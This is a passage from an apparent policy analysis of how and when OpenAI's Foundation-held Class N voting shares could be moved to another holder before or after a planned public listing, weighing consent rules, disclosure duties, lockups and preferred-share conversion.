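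Moving the votes would be easier before OpenAI lists its shares. If the certificate of incorporation needs an amendment, a private company can usually collect written consents from a fairly small group of stockholders. A listed company normally has to send every voting stockholder a detailed proxy statement and hold a meeting. It would also have to announce a change of control within four business days, and the news could move its share price sharply. Investors who had bought shares shortly before the announcement might sue, arguing that OpenAI had hidden the plan. If the votes moved before the listing, the prospectus could describe the vote-holder, and investors could decide whether to accept it.

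The offering could also delay a transfer. Large stockholders usually promise the banks that manage a listing not to transfer their shares for about six months. If that promise covered Class N, the Foundation would need the banks' permission to transfer it then. The stock exchanges' limits on reducing public stockholders' votes would also apply.

A listing would remove one obstacle, because preferred shares usually become ordinary shares when a company goes public, and their holders would then lose any special veto over amendments. But waiting for a listing would expose the split to all the other difficulties.

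Acting early is also risky because investors who dislike the Foundation's control could use the negotiations over the certificate to ask for weaker Class N rights. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the offering, and on the Foundation to publish its approval of any change that requires it.

The attorneys general spent more than a year on the 2025 restructuring, so a split might not be ready before a listing in 2027. The Foundation could still ask the company to amend its certificate before the listing, so that Class N keeps all its rights if it passes to an independent charity with the same mission. The board could choose the vote-holder later without asking public stockholders to change the certificate.
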